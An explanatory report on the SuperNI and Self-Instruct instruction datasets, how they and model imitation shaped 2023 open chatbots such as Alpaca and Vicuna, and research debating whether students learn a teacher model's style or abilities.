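# Daniel Khashabi's instruction datasets and the debate over synthetic data and model imitation

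## What are Super-NaturalInstructions and Self-Instruct?

Super-NaturalInstructions and Self-Instruct are 2022 research projects on getting language models to follow written instructions. Super-NaturalInstructions (SuperNI for short) is a collection of 1,616 language tasks with human-written instructions. Self-Instruct is a method in which a model generates similar tasks and answers them, and the same model is then trained on the results. Daniel Khashabi, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, co-authored both. Yizhong Wang, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, led both.

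Both projects respond to a weakness of base models, which are language models trained only to predict text. A base model continues whatever text it receives. If that text is a request, the model may continue with an answer, but it may also continue with a second request, because many web pages contain only lists of questions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, illustrates this with a small base model that treats an instruction as text to complete. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on the InstructGPT models, OpenAI researchers argued that predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

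Instruction tuning is further training of a base model on instructions paired with good responses. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but training on these pairs makes an answer the most likely continuation of a request. The effect seems to go deeper than formatting. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites evidence that tuning adjusts a model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, so that they pick up relationships relevant to the instruction. It also cites answering with the help of retrieved documents as a case where base models still do better.

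InstructGPT showed that training models to follow instructions works, but OpenAI did not release the data, so outsiders could not tell which factors mattered. In *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built a public dataset large enough to find out. In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) then tried to do without most of the human-written data.

### Khashabi's part

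SuperNI has 40 authors. Wang and Swaroop Mishra share first place, and Khashabi is last, a position that in computer science usually goes to a senior author who supervised the work. Self-Instruct has seven authors, with Wang first, Khashabi second-to-last, and Hannaneh Hajishirzi, one of Wang's two doctoral advisers, last. In a doctoral dissertation, *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models*, Wang (2025) thanks Khashabi for supervising "two of my most influential projects". Wang does not name the projects there, but they are most likely SuperNI and Self-Instruct, which fill the first two research chapters. The thanks are in a passage about mentors at the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. Khashabi was a postdoctoral researcher there after receiving a doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 2019, according to a profile on Underline,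 a site for conference talks.

Khashabi also worked with Mishra, Chitta Baral and Hajishirzi on SuperNI's predecessor, NaturalInstructions, a set of 61 tasks. SuperNI describes tasks in a simplified version of the NaturalInstructions format. In the research statement *Building the Data Foundation for Open and Sustainable AI Development*, Wang claims to have proposed SuperNI's unified format and the Self-Instruct pipeline. These accounts are compatible, since Khashabi helped create the starting point and supervised, while Wang led the new work. It's unclear from them who had which idea, so this report credits the findings below to the teams.

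### SuperNI: 1,616 tasks in one format

Every task in SuperNI has a definition, examples and instances. The definition explains in plain language how to turn an input into an output, in about 57 words on average. Positive examples show correct outputs and negative examples show wrong ones, each with a short explanation. The instances are inputs with their acceptable outputs, about 3,100 per task. One task uses transcripts of people negotiating over camping supplies. Its definition describes small talk as a cooperative strategy for building rapport, and the model must output "Yes" if an utterance contains small talk and "No" otherwise. The correct output is "Yes" when a speaker wishes the other side a wonderful camping trip and "No" when a speaker says they also need food.

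The tasks came from 88 contributors, including people who answered a public call and students on a course at Arizona State University. They adapted existing datasets, reused by-products of crowdsourcing such as quality ratings, or made up simple synthetic tasks like finding the longest palindrome in a string. An automatic check screened each submission for missing fields, duplicates and unbalanced labels. One or two other contributors then reviewed it, typically over four to six rounds, until they found the instruction clear and sufficient for an average speaker to do the task. For English tasks, crowdworkers also gave feedback, which one author used to revise the definitions. The collection covers 76 task types and 55 languages, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it leans towards English and short answers.

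SuperNI serves as both a training set and a test. The team reserved 12 whole categories for testing, including textual entailment (judging whether one statement follows from another), title generation and grammar correction. These categories contain 119 English tasks and 35 in other languages. The team used the remaining tasks for training, after dropping any that shared a source dataset with a test task, which left 757 for the English experiments. A model trained on those 757 tasks has to rely on the instructions when tested on the 119, because its SuperNI training included no tasks from the test categories.

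The team used ROUGE-L to score answers across such different tasks. It measures how far two texts share the same words in the same order. Its common balanced form is 2L / (m + n), where m and n are the numbers of words in the two texts and L is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both, allowing gaps. Scores range from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for identical texts, and are usually reported multiplied by 100.

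The team then trained T5, an 11-billion-parameter pretrained model from Google, on the SuperNI training tasks and called the result Tk-Instruct. Given a prompt with the task definition and two positive examples, Tk-Instruct scored 62.0 on the 119 unseen English tasks, while InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, scored 52.1. A T5 model trained on labelled instances of the test tasks scored 74.3, which the team took as an estimate of the ceiling. Crowdworkers broadly confirmed the ranking, judging Tk-Instruct's answer at least as good as the reference answer in 77% of cases and InstructGPT's in 65%.

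The comparison gives Tk-Instruct an advantage, because it was trained on hundreds of tasks in exactly the format of the test, while OpenAI tuned InstructGPT on its own users' requests. ROUGE-L is also an imperfect measure. On grammar correction, where most of a sentence stays the same, copying the input unchanged scores 87, one point below Tk-Instruct, according to the breakdown in Wang's dissertation. And a 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT by two points on ROUGE-L, but crowdworkers rated the two equally. The overall ranking looks sound, but small differences in ROUGE-L are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

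Increasing the number of training tasks from 128 to all 757 raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter T5 from 48.4 to 54.3. The growth was log-linear, with each doubling of the number of tasks adding a little over two points. Adding more instances of each task helped only up to about 64 per task. Larger models also did better at every step, but training on more tasks could make up for a model's smaller size. A smaller T5 trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, nearly the same as the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128.

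Some parts of the instruction also helped more than others. A model trained and tested on definitions alone scored 45.0. Adding two positive examples raised the score to 54.3, then adding two negative examples did not change it, and adding the explanations lowered it to 52.6.

### How Self-Instruct generates its own tasks

If the number of different tasks matters so much, the bottleneck is people's ability to think of them. Wang presents Self-Instruct as a direct response to this. Tasks that researchers write are expensive, often short, and tend to be familiar exercises such as question answering, whereas a base model's training text covers a far wider range of human needs. Wang and colleagues tested the method on the largest GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model.

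1. The pool of tasks starts with 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one worked instance. The authors and their labmates wrote these from scratch, without reference to existing datasets or to the test tasks.
2. A script draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two that the model generated earlier. It prints them as a numbered list under the heading "Come up with a series of tasks" and breaks off at number nine. GPT-3 continues the list.
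3. For each new instruction, GPT-3 labels the task as classification or not, where classification means a small, fixed set of possible answers. The prompt for this step shows 31 instructions with the right label, 12 of them classification tasks.
4. GPT-3 writes instances. For most tasks it produces an input and then the output. For classification tasks the order is reversed, so that GPT-3 lists the possible labels and then writes an input to fit each one.
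5. Filters discard unsuitable material, the surviving tasks join the pool, and the loop starts again.

The team reversed the order in step 4 because, when GPT-3 wrote the inputs first, they tended to fall under a single label. For example, when the task was to detect grammatical errors, it usually wrote sentences without any. Starting from the label makes the examples somewhat more balanced across labels.

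Self-Instruct is designed to work around a weakness of base models. GPT-3 could not reliably follow instructions, but it could continue a list or a pattern, so each prompt in the loop gives it one to continue.

Step 5 uses ROUGE-L again, this time to detect near-duplicates. A new instruction enters the pool only if its score against every instruction already there is below 0.7. Suppose the pool contains "Find the largest number in the list" and GPT-3 proposes "Find the smallest number in the list". Each has seven words, and six of them (find, the, number, in, the, list) match in order. The score is 2 × 6 / (7 + 7), or about 0.86, so the filter rejects the proposal even though it is a different task. "Which value here is the greatest?" would pass, although it asks for the same thing as the instruction in the pool, because the two share only the word "the" and the score is 2 × 1 / (7 + 6),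 or about 0.15. The filter therefore enforces variety of wording, which is easy to compute but an imperfect proxy for variety of tasks.

Other rules remove instructions with words such as "image" or "graph", which refer to material a text model can't process. They also remove instructions that are too long or too short, outputs that repeat the input, exact duplicates, and instances that give different outputs for the same input.

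In the last step, the team trained GPT-3 on the data GPT-3 had generated. They joined each instruction and input into a prompt, varied the layout so that the model would not depend on one format, and trained it to produce the output. This makes Self-Instruct a form of self-training, in which the same model produces the training answers and learns from them. Wang and colleagues contrast it with Unnatural Instructions, a parallel project that took its seeds from SuperNI and generated its data with an InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had already tuned. Generating the Self-Instruct data cost about $600, and the training run cost another $338.

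### What Self-Instruct achieved in 2022

The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances. The tasks include writing a letter from a neglected cat to its owner, filling in a job application form, and writing a program that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius. One of the authors audited a sample and found that many of the answers were wrong, but training on the Self-Instruct data still raised GPT-3's score on SuperNI's 119 English test tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT-001, the version of InstructGPT closest to this set-up, scored 40.8.

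These numbers are not comparable with the 62.0 and 52.1 above, because the prompts differ. The Self-Instruct team gave the models only each task's definition, without examples.

| Model | Definition only | Definition and two examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T5, further trained to continue text (11B) | 25.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-3 (175B) | 6.8 | 45.0 |
| GPT-3 after Self-Instruct (175B) | 39.9 | – |
| InstructGPT-001 (175B) | 40.8 | 52.1 |

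Untuned GPT-3's scores in the table depended heavily on whether it was given examples. With two examples to copy the pattern from, it came within about seven points of InstructGPT, but with only the task definition it scored less than half of the 14.2 that a program gets by copying the input. It seems unlikely that GPT-3 had the ability to do the tasks only when it was shown examples.

GPT-3 scored low partly because it often failed to stop. Wang and colleagues found that it usually produced irrelevant and repetitive text, and they let it run for up to 1,024 tokens, compared with 128 in the SuperNI experiments. Extra text sharply lowers a ROUGE-L score. A correct one-word answer followed by 99 words of rambling earns 2 × 1 / (1 + 100), or about 2 points out of 100. The 33-point gain is real, but an unknown share of it comes from learning to stop after answering.

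The paper's second experiment is more informative here because people scored the responses. Its authors wrote 252 new instructions that users might plausibly give, on topics such as email, social media and programming. Two of them then graded the models' responses without knowing which model had written each one. Their agreement was moderate. The published figures are from one grader, but the other's grades showed the same trends. Untuned GPT-3 gave one acceptable response out of 252. Another 64 were relevant but seriously flawed, a grade that included good answers followed by irrelevant text. After Self-Instruct, GPT-3 gave 161 acceptable responses, about five percentage points behind the 173 from InstructGPT-001, the oldest InstructGPT model in the comparison. OpenAI's newer versions were already well ahead in 2022, with 208 for InstructGPT-002 and 222 for InstructGPT-003.

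The same experiment shows how much the choice of training tasks matters. GPT-3 trained on SuperNI's human-written tasks scored 49.5 on SuperNI's test, almost ten points above the Self-Instruct version, but on the 252 new instructions it gave only 104 acceptable responses, compared with the Self-Instruct version's 161. Wang and colleagues attribute its higher SuperNI score to the similar style and format of the training and test tasks, and they note that the training tasks skew towards classification. Training on both datasets gave the highest SuperNI score, 51.6.

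More generated data helped only up to a point. When GPT-3 was trained on only the 175 seed tasks, 31.0% of its responses to the new instructions earned the top grade, up from none. Training on the full set of 52,445 instructions raised this to 44.4%, with little further gain after 16,000. On SuperNI's test, the gains flattened even earlier, at a few hundred instructions. Most of GPT-3's improvement at answering requests thus came from a small number of human-written examples. Improving the answers still helped after adding more tasks did not. When the team had InstructGPT-003 rewrite the outputs, the share of top grades rose by another ten points.

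## How did they shape the open models of 2023?

Later projects could borrow four things from SuperNI and Self-Instruct: SuperNI's training tasks, the tasks it reserved for testing, the Self-Instruct recipe with its 175 seed tasks, and the 52,445 instructions that GPT-3 had generated. Google and Meta used SuperNI's training tasks. The university teams that built open chatbots in 2023 were more interested in the Self-Instruct recipe, and the best-known team used a different model to generate the data.

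### SuperNI as training data and as a test

Google's use of SuperNI is the best documented. Google combined public instruction data into the Flan Collection, a large set used to train its Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM models. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) count 1,836 tasks in the set, 1,556 of which are in SuperNI. However, SuperNI made up only about 25% of the training mixture. Meta gave it the same share in OPT-IML, a similar collection.

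SuperNI may not have contributed much to the results. Longpre and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 on an equal mix of all their sources, then left out one source at a time. Without SuperNI, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 47.3 to 46.8, and scores on the other two groups of tests rose by about a point. Leaving out the most useful source for MMLU lowered that score by 2.6 points. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a model may stop benefiting when too many tasks come from one source, and give SuperNI as an example. The OPT-IML team also found limited gains from adding more of SuperNI, which they related to its unusual format.

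The SuperNI team's finding about the number of tasks held up better. In Google's experiments, scores on unfamiliar tests again rose log-linearly with the number of training tasks, and for all but the smallest model they kept rising up to the full 1,836.

In the research statement, Wang also lists Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's first LLaMA among the models that drew on SuperNI, but does not explain how either company used it.

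SuperNI became less useful as a test once models were trained on it. It reserved 154 tasks for testing, but Google left only about 60 of SuperNI's tasks out of the Flan Collection. Even if every omitted task was a test task, the Flan models must have trained on more than 90 of the 154. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem in 2022, when they used SuperNI to test Self-Instruct. They left out OpenAI's newer models because those had probably already been trained on user data that included the test tasks.

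### Replacing GPT-3's answers with a stronger model's

Wang and colleagues described Self-Instruct as a kind of distillation in which GPT-3 was both teacher and student. In the variant where InstructGPT-003 rewrote the outputs, they kept GPT-3's instructions and inputs, so the ten-point rise in top grades came from better outputs.

This small experiment matters for the later debate because it changes what the student could learn. Apart from the human-written seed tasks, a model trained on its own outputs gets only text it could already produce. It can learn when to stop, what format people expect and how to apply knowledge it already has. A stronger teacher's answers may also contain facts and reasoning that the student lacks. But they have the teacher's tone and typical length too, and we can't tell from a higher average grade which of these the student picked up.

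A student model that learns from a stronger teacher, such as InstructGPT, also benefits indirectly from human labour, because OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on human annotations.

Meta later reported a similar contrast between teachers. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 improved significantly at programming when trained on data from a larger model. In initial experiments, training the 405-billion-parameter version on its own data did not help, and could even make it worse, so Meta checked the generated solutions for correctness and kept only those that passed. Wang lists Llama 3 among the models that Self-Instruct helped to improve. In both methods, a model produces examples, a filter removes bad ones and the rest become training data. Meta's filter is much stricter, though, since Self-Instruct's rules could not tell whether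 an answer was right.

Meta followed the recipe more explicitly for Code Llama-Instruct, a 2023 programming model. *A Survey on Data Synthesis and Augmentation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes how Meta used Llama 2 to generate coding problems and Code Llama to generate the unit tests and solutions. Meta combined these with its proprietary instruction data.

### Alpaca

In March 2023, a Stanford team made the stronger-teacher variant its main method. Academic researchers had no easily accessible model that came close to OpenAI's, so Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) set out to build one, *Alpaca*, on a small budget. They started with the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta had just released. For instruction data, they used text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that the Self-Instruct paper calls InstructGPT-003.

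They started from the same 175 seed tasks as Self-Instruct. However, text-davinci-003 wrote the new instructions and inputs as well as the answers, so the teacher had a larger role than in the Self-Instruct side experiment. The project's documentation, in a copy on the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists four other changes:

- A new prompt told the model explicitly what the instructions should be like.
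- The model generated 20 instructions at a time, which greatly reduced the cost.
- The pipeline no longer treated classification tasks differently from other tasks.
- Each instruction had only one instance.

The new prompt was possible because text-davinci-003, unlike base GPT-3, could reliably follow instructions. Dropping the separate treatment of classification simplified the pipeline, but it also removed the step Wang and colleagues had added to stop examples from falling under a single label.

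The resulting Alpaca dataset had 52,000 examples, which are different from the 52,445 instructions in the Self-Instruct dataset. The Stanford team used Self-Instruct's seed tasks and method but replaced its data with their own, which they found much more diverse in a preliminary study. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the original Self-Instruct dataset among those in wide use.

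Generating *Alpaca*'s data cost less than $500, and training took three hours on eight A100 processors, for less than $100. Self-Instruct had cost about $940 in total and produced a version of GPT-3 that ran only on OpenAI's servers, but anyone with LLaMA's weights could repeat Stanford's training run. In a comment reposted in a LessWrong discussion of *Alpaca*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, said people did not realise "what a big deal it is" that Stanford had done this so cheaply.

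Alpaca's five student authors compared its responses with those of text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. They used inputs from the 252 instructions that the Self-Instruct team had written for its human evaluation. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89, which surprised the team, given Alpaca's size. With 179 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. The judges had also built the model, and the team acknowledged that the test might be limited in scale and diversity. The result is good evidence that the judges liked Alpaca's answers to everyday requests about as much as text-davinci-003's, but much weaker evidence about harder tasks.

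Taori and colleagues acknowledged that Alpaca made up facts even more often than text-davinci-003. It gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, for example, which the city had not been since 1974. It could also produce toxic text, stereotypes and well-written misinformation. They observed that Alpaca's answers took on the general style of its training data and were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, because text-davinci-003's were short. They later shut down the public demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

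### Where other models got their data

Other teams got their instructions elsewhere. Researchers at Berkeley and four other universities released the chatbot Vicuna later the same month. According to LMSYS's announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), the team collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. The team removed some unsuitable or low-quality conversations, split up long ones and tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on the resulting data for about $300.

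LMSYS based Vicuna more on Alpaca's code than on Self-Instruct. It adapted Alpaca's training scripts to handle conversations with several turns and raised the maximum text length from 512 to 2,048 tokens. Real people had written the requests in the training data, so LMSYS used no seed tasks or loop to generate new ones. It also rejected the Self-Instruct evaluation set, because the best chatbots now answered its questions so well that human judges had trouble telling them apart. Instead, it used 80 new questions and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

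The Decoder's news article *Vicuna* describes Vicuna as an example of the "Alpaca formula", which means tuning a LLaMA model on ChatGPT's output. The label is accurate for the answers, but it doesn't distinguish instructions written by a model, as in Alpaca, from instructions written by people, as in Vicuna.

Koala, a Berkeley chatbot from April 2023, also relied largely on conversations that users had shared. WizardLM had ChatGPT rewrite model-written instructions to make them harder, for instance by adding constraints or requiring more steps of reasoning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) includes such evolutionary methods among the work on synthetic data that followed Self-Instruct.

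Unnatural Instructions appeared in the same month as Self-Instruct, before Alpaca. Its seed examples came from SuperNI, which thus also supplied examples for a model to imitate. Longpre and colleagues list about 64,000 examples in the dataset. For Dolly 2.0, by contrast, employees of the software company Databricks wrote about 15,000 instructions and answers themselves, which the company used to tune Pythia, an openly licensed base model.

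| Model or dataset | Student | Source of the instructions | Source of the answers (teacher) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 (175B) | GPT-3, from 175 seed tasks | GPT-3 |
| Unnatural Instructions | T5 (11B) | InstructGPT-002, from SuperNI seeds | InstructGPT-002 |
| Alpaca | LLaMA (7B) | text-davinci-003, from the same 175 seed tasks | text-davinci-003 |
| Vicuna | LLaMA (13B) | ChatGPT users | ChatGPT |
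| Koala | LLaMA (13B) | Mostly ChatGPT users | Mostly ChatGPT |
| WizardLM | LLaMA (7B) | ChatGPT, rewriting Alpaca's instructions | ChatGPT |
| Dolly 2.0 | Pythia (12B) | Databricks employees | Databricks employees (no teacher model) |

Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala and WizardLM are all cases of model imitation, because the answers they were trained on came wholly or mostly from closed OpenAI models. Only Alpaca used the Self-Instruct loop directly, while WizardLM built on data the loop had produced. Criticism of imitation applies to Self-Instruct only in part, because the original method did not use a stronger model as a teacher, and a project could imitate ChatGPT without using Self-Instruct.

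### OpenAI's terms of use

Taori and colleagues gave three reasons for prohibiting commercial use of Alpaca. Meta's licence for LLaMA allowed only non-commercial use, OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003 to develop models that compete with OpenAI, and Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures. They released the data under a non-commercial licence. They eventually published the difference between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's, which is useless without LLaMA's weights.

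The Self-Instruct team had largely avoided this problem. Their data also came from an OpenAI model, but they tuned GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service, so they did not create a rival model outside it. Anyone who trained a different model on their released data would face the same question as Stanford. It was also unclear whether the restriction applied to someone who only downloaded a dataset that an OpenAI user had published, because OpenAI's terms are an agreement with its users and that person may never have accepted them.

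Most other projects responded much as Stanford did. LMSYS limited Vicuna's demo to non-commercial use, subject to LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms and ShareGPT's privacy practices. It published the model and code but said it had no plan to release the conversations. Koala's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, restricts the weights to academic research under the same three sets of conditions. The European Open Source AI Index, which records how open AI models are, still listed those conditions for Koala in March 2026.

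Databricks trained the first version of Dolly on Alpaca's data, which ruled out commercial use. For Dolly 2.0, it avoided the restriction by having its own employees write the data, so it could let other companies use both the data and the model. Meta used its own models to generate the synthetic data for Code Llama-Instruct, an option only for organisations that already had strong models.

The more often teams reused and rewrote each other's data, the harder it became to know which terms applied. For Tülu 3, a later series of open models, Wang checked the origin and licence of each dataset by hand to produce training data that companies could use. Wang says this does not scale to many sources, and the tracking starts to fail once people have transformed a dataset in many ways. By 2023, WizardLM's instructions had already been through two such steps, since text-davinci-003 generated Alpaca's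 instructions from the 175 seed tasks and ChatGPT then rewrote them.

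## Do models trained on another model's answers learn its style or its abilities?

People or GPT-4 judged Alpaca and Vicuna by choosing the answers they preferred, and a student model can do well in such a comparison by sounding like its teacher. In May 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley trained their own imitators of ChatGPT to test whether such models also gained its abilities. They concluded in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that the imitators had mostly learned its style. Seven of the eight researchers had used the same method to build Koala, released the month before.

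### The Berkeley experiment

The students were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. The team first tried broad imitation, or copying ChatGPT's behaviour across all kinds of requests. They collected public ChatGPT answers from about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers in a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on chat servers. They trained the students on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this data.

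Then 71 crowdworkers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The ratings soon stopped improving as the students were trained on more imitation data. The prompts excluded programming because crowdworkers could not reliably check those answers.

On tests with right and wrong answers, however, the 13-billion-parameter student's scores stayed flat or fell as the amount of imitation data grew. Starting from a larger base model raised scores steadily. The team used MMLU, Natural Questions (short factual questions) and HumanEval (programming), and later added GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

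Meanwhile, the students' answers became much more like ChatGPT's. The last column below compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit on how similar even a perfect copy's answers could be.

| Similarity to a ChatGPT answer | LLaMA before training | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
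| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation between answer lengths | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

In one example, ChatGPT and the student had to explain how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. Both began with an overview, listed the differences and ended with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the student's was completely wrong, but a crowdworker who didn't know the subject would have had trouble telling the difference.

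### Broad and targeted imitation

Copying a single skill worked better. For Natural Questions, the team started with ten questions and answers, showed ChatGPT five at a time and had it write 6,000 more. This resembles the Self-Instruct loop, which they cite, but uses a stronger model to write the examples. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), the conference version of the paper, adds a test of news summaries, using ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages as training data.

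| LLaMA-13B | Natural Questions | News summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 20 | 27.3 |
| After broad imitation | 15 | 30.7 |
| After targeted imitation | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | 39.9 |

ChatGPT scores 31 on Natural Questions, 11 points more than the base model. Targeted imitation closes 7 points of that gap, while broad imitation widens it by 5. On summaries, where the gap is 12.6 points, broad imitation closes 3.4 and targeted imitation 6.3. Broad imitation therefore has some benefit, but the summary score is based on word overlap with a reference text, so it can also rise when only the form improves.

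The form of the answers may explain much of the Natural Questions result too. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference, and the student trained on broad data had learned to write like a chatbot. Gudibande and colleagues attribute such losses to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The targeted data, by contrast, consisted of answers a few words long, as the test requires. Since 6,000 questions can cover only a small part of the facts in the test, much of the seven-point gain probably came from learning to answer in the required form.

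This would fit the team's own explanation, which is that a model gets most of its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and a modest amount of tuning only teaches it to draw on them. That is plausible given that LLaMA-13B was pretrained on about a trillion tokens, over 6,000 times the largest imitation set. The team also warns that training a student to state facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess. They advised open developers to build better base models, and to use imitation mainly as a cheap replacement for human-written tuning data. Imitation worked well for that purpose, and also made the students' text less toxic.

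Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the comparison. ChatGPT might have seen some of the test questions in training, which would exaggerate its lead. They also trained students only directly on answers they had collected by simple methods. Having ChatGPT give feedback on a student's own attempts, or choosing the questions more cleverly, might have worked better. They were more cautious in the 2024 version, replacing the abstract's description of imitation as "a false promise" with the claim that it falls short of its full promise in many ways.

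### How far the critique applies to Self-Instruct

The abstract names Alpaca and Self-Instruct as examples of improving a weaker model with a stronger one's outputs. This is accurate for Alpaca, but in Self-Instruct it applies only to the side experiment with InstructGPT-003. In the main experiment, the teacher was no stronger than the student.

The Berkeley team's explanation helps make sense of Self-Instruct, since tuning that mainly brings out existing knowledge doesn't need a stronger teacher. Wang and colleagues similarly thought that most of the gains might go to kinds of tasks common in the pretraining text, and that the method might be unreliable on unusual ones.

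The warning about human judges applies more directly to Self-Instruct, because neither of its main experiments measured factual knowledge separately. But its graders were probably harder to fool than crowdworkers, since they had written the instructions themselves.

### Replies from 2023

LIMA, a model released the same month, supports the view that tuning mostly teaches style. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 examples, without a teacher model. They took 750 from online forums and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from SuperNI. Crowdworkers comparing answers to 300 prompts preferred LIMA's or saw no clear difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% with text-davinci-003. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

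This led the team to propose the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis: a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which formats to use with people. In a small test of conversations, adding 30 example dialogues to the training data raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1%. So few dialogues probably taught the model little beyond format.

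LIMA is good evidence that a strong base model needs few examples to become a pleasant assistant. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because it relies mostly on the kind of preference ratings that at first misled the Berkeley team. It also doesn't show what a model might learn from another model's answers, because its training data included none.

In June 2023, the first Tülu study, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), tested this more directly. Yizhong Wang and Hannaneh Hajishirzi were among its authors, but Khashabi was not. The researchers tuned LLaMA-13B separately on each of 12 instruction datasets and gave all the resulting models the same tests. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to text-davinci-003's.

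| Training data for LLaMA-13B | MMLU | GSM8K (mathematics) | BBH (reasoning) | TyDiQA (many languages) | HumanEval (programming) | Preferred by GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| Self-Instruct | 30.4 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 5.0% |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9% |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5% |
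| Human-written reasoning steps | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0% |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 67.9 | 76.0 | 66.1 | 51.9 | 88.4 | 83.6% |

Training on ShareGPT conversations raised four of the five benchmark scores, which was unexpected given the Berkeley results. It closed 7 points of the 25.6-point gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT on MMLU and 12.5 points of the 61.5-point gap on GSM8K, but made answers in languages other than English much worse. Wang, Ivison and colleagues replied to Gudibande and colleagues that imitation data can bring significant improvements if it covers a wide range of skills, but agreed that existing datasets did not bring student models close to the best proprietary models.

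It's unclear why the two studies disagree about ShareGPT. Different testing methods may explain some of the disagreement on MMLU. The Tülu team gave no worked examples before each question and the Berkeley team gave five, so part of the Tülu gain could come from learning how to answer. That doesn't explain the disagreement on GSM8K, where both teams gave examples. Training settings may also have contributed. The Berkeley paper gives a learning rate of 0.002, which is 200 times LIMA's starting rate. The learning rate controls the size of each training update, and if this figure isn't a misprint, such large updates could have damaged the knowledge the student models already had.

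Training a different model on GPT-3's Self-Instruct data lowered all five scores, and Wang, Ivison and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's answers were too poor. Training on human-written reasoning steps had the opposite effect to a good imitation of style, producing the highest mathematics score of any single dataset but answers that GPT-4 preferred only 6% of the time.

Like the earlier Berkeley study, the Tülu study found that preference ratings are unreliable. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, a model's win rate with GPT-4 as judge had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in its answers. GPT-4 also rated a 7-billion-parameter Tülu above a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data, but human experts found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

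Microsoft's *Orca* (2023) tested whether a model learns more when its teacher explains its answers. The researchers tuned LLaMA-13B on about five million answers from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4, using prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The resulting model more than doubled Vicuna-13B's score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and roughly matched ChatGPT's. This was much stronger evidence of learned ability than a preference rating. But Orca was trained on both richer answers and far more of them than the Berkeley models were, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

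Base models improved as well. In *Camels in a Changing Climate* (November 2023), Ivison, Wang and colleagues reported that Tülu 2, based on Llama 2, matched or beat a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on several benchmarks. Better data and a further round of training on preferences also contributed to this result, so both sides of the 2023 argument could cite it.

### Distilled reasoning models

The strongest evidence that students can gain abilities came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, and six smaller students. The students were existing Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had tuned on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1. This was distillation but not imitation in the 2023 sense, because DeepSeek owned the teacher. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024,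 a difficult school mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers to practice problems, it solved 47.0%.

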